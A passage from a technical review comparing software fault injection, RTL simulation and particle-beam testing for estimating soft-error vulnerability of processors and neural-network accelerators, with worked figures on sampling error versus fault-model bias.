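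On one design, the Cortex-A72, the simpler method put 13 of the 45 pairs of programs in the wrong order. Guessing would get about half wrong, so the method has some value, but it isn't reliable enough for close decisions. Software injection did better on ENFOR-SA's ten networks, reversing 7 of 45 pairs and tying one in the published averages. Some of the reversed pairs differed by very little in RTL.

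One reason for the errors on processors is that an injector that starts from a program's instructions cannot produce faults in data the program no longer uses. For example, a bit may flip in a cache after the program has written its output there, and another device then reads the damaged data. Such faults made up 29% on average, and up to 62%, of the faults that got past the hardware.

Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos also tried to correct the simpler estimates by weighting them by the mix of faults that reached the software in their hardware simulations. The corrected estimates still hardly changed between processor designs, although the actual vulnerability did. FIdelity's similar approach probably works better because an accelerator's data registers hold numbers that also exist in the network software. A general-purpose processor has no simple correspondence between its hardware state and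 the software's values.

Results also depend on which parts of the processor a study covers. An earlier comparison by Cho and colleagues included RTL, but Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos object that it left out the caches and other memory arrays because it assumed they were protected. Many commercial processors leave some of these arrays unprotected. *Rethinking Error Injection*, a presentation from UT Austin and Stanford, cites the earlier comparison as evidence that flipping single bits in software-visible registers and memory gives the wrong rates of silent errors and detected failures.

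### Particle-beam tests

A beam test doesn't require choosing a fault model, because the particles cause the faults. It also makes failures frequent enough to observe. Without the beam, a chip at the automotive limit of 10 failures in a billion hours would fail about once in 11,400 years.

Beam tests can reveal errors that an injector leaves out. Ruospo and colleagues' survey describes an experiment that exposed only the memory holding a convolutional network's weights to neutrons. The memory developed single wrong bits, stuck cells and errors in whole blocks. An injector that scatters independent bit flips over the weights would reproduce only the single wrong bits.

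Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos note that a beam test shows how often a system fails but usually not where the fault began. Some researchers therefore combine beam tests with fault injection. The survey describes a study that used both a neutron beam and fault injection on a graphics processor running a 54-layer object detector. In *Understanding Soft Error Resiliency of BlueGene/Q Compute Chip through Hardware Proton Irradiation*, Cher, Gupta and colleagues (2014) paired proton irradiation of a supercomputer chip with software injection to study how the chip's protection and its applications interact.

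Beam results have sampling error too. With 100 observed failures, the 95% margin on the failure rate is about 20%, so a beam test could easily detect a fivefold error in a simulator but not a 10% error. None of the papers on the simulators in the table reports a beam test. Only the Ares paper reports a check against faulty hardware, and low voltage caused those faults.

### More runs do not correct the fault model

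Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of injections, so a hundred times as many runs make the margin ten times smaller. An error in the fault model stays the same. The results for the vision transformer DeiT-T illustrate this, with margins at 99% confidence and every injection treated as independent:

| Injections | Software estimate | RTL estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.95% ± 2.4 | 0.91% ± 0.8 |
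| 100,000 | 9.95% ± 0.24 | 0.91% ± 0.08 |
| 10 million | 9.95% ± 0.02 | 0.91% ± 0.01 |

For estimating the array's vulnerability, a thousand RTL injections are more informative than ten million software injections, because the software estimate is centered on the wrong value even though its margin of error is narrower.

A precise estimate can also lead to the wrong decision. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos added protection against silent errors to the hash program. With 2,000 software injections per version, the failure probability fell from 87.4% to 26.3%, far more than the sampling margin of about 3 points. In the full-system simulation, the failure probability rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The protected program took 2.1 times as long to run, which gave faults more time to cause a crash. More software injections would have reduced the sampling margin without revealing this increase.

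Even the better model needs enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. The processor's large second-level cache holds about 96% of the bits in the full-system estimate, and its failure probability was 2.1% without the protection and 2.4% with it. With 2,000 faults each, that is about 42 failures against 48, which could easily be chance. The 95% margin on the overall rise of 0.7 points works out at about 0.9 points, so the protection may not have made the system worse. But the data rule out anything close to the threefold improvement that the software injections suggested.

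### The right network or the right fault

The argument for fast, approximate tools is that an exact result for a small network may be a poor guide to the network a designer wants to use. RxNN's results support this. In its simulations, LeNet lost almost no accuracy but ResNet-50 lost 32%, and simulating LeNet in more detail would not have revealed that loss.

ENFOR-SA's results allow a rough test of the argument. Suppose a designer can choose between a software estimate for the right network and an RTL result for a different one. Taking each of the ten networks as the target and each of the other nine as its substitute gives 90 such choices. Measured by ratio, the substitute's RTL result was closer to the truth in 66 cases, the software estimate was closer in 23, and one was a tie.

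This favours the exact fault, but the test made its task easier because all ten networks are ImageNet classifiers run on the same simulated array. A three-layer digit classifier would be a much worse substitute for any of them. Even in this test, software injection could be more accurate when the networks differed a lot. MobileNetV2's RTL result is nine times too high for ResNeXt32, while the software estimate from ResNeXt32 itself is 5.5 times too high.

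A designer can also use a few detailed simulations to correct many fast ones. Dividing the software estimates for the eight convolutional networks by 2.9, their average overestimate, brings each within a factor of 1.9 of its RTL value. The same correction would leave the estimates for the two transformers almost four times too high, so the detailed runs have to include the type of network being estimated. The correction is also tested here on the same eight networks used to calculate it, so the error for a new network could be larger than a factor of 1.9.

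For arrays like ENFOR-SA's, researchers seldom have to choose between fidelity and speed, because simulating the faulty tile in RTL adds only 6% to the run time. They still have to choose for memristor hardware, permanent faults and faults that involve the whole chip, where a detailed simulation of a large network can take weeks or years.
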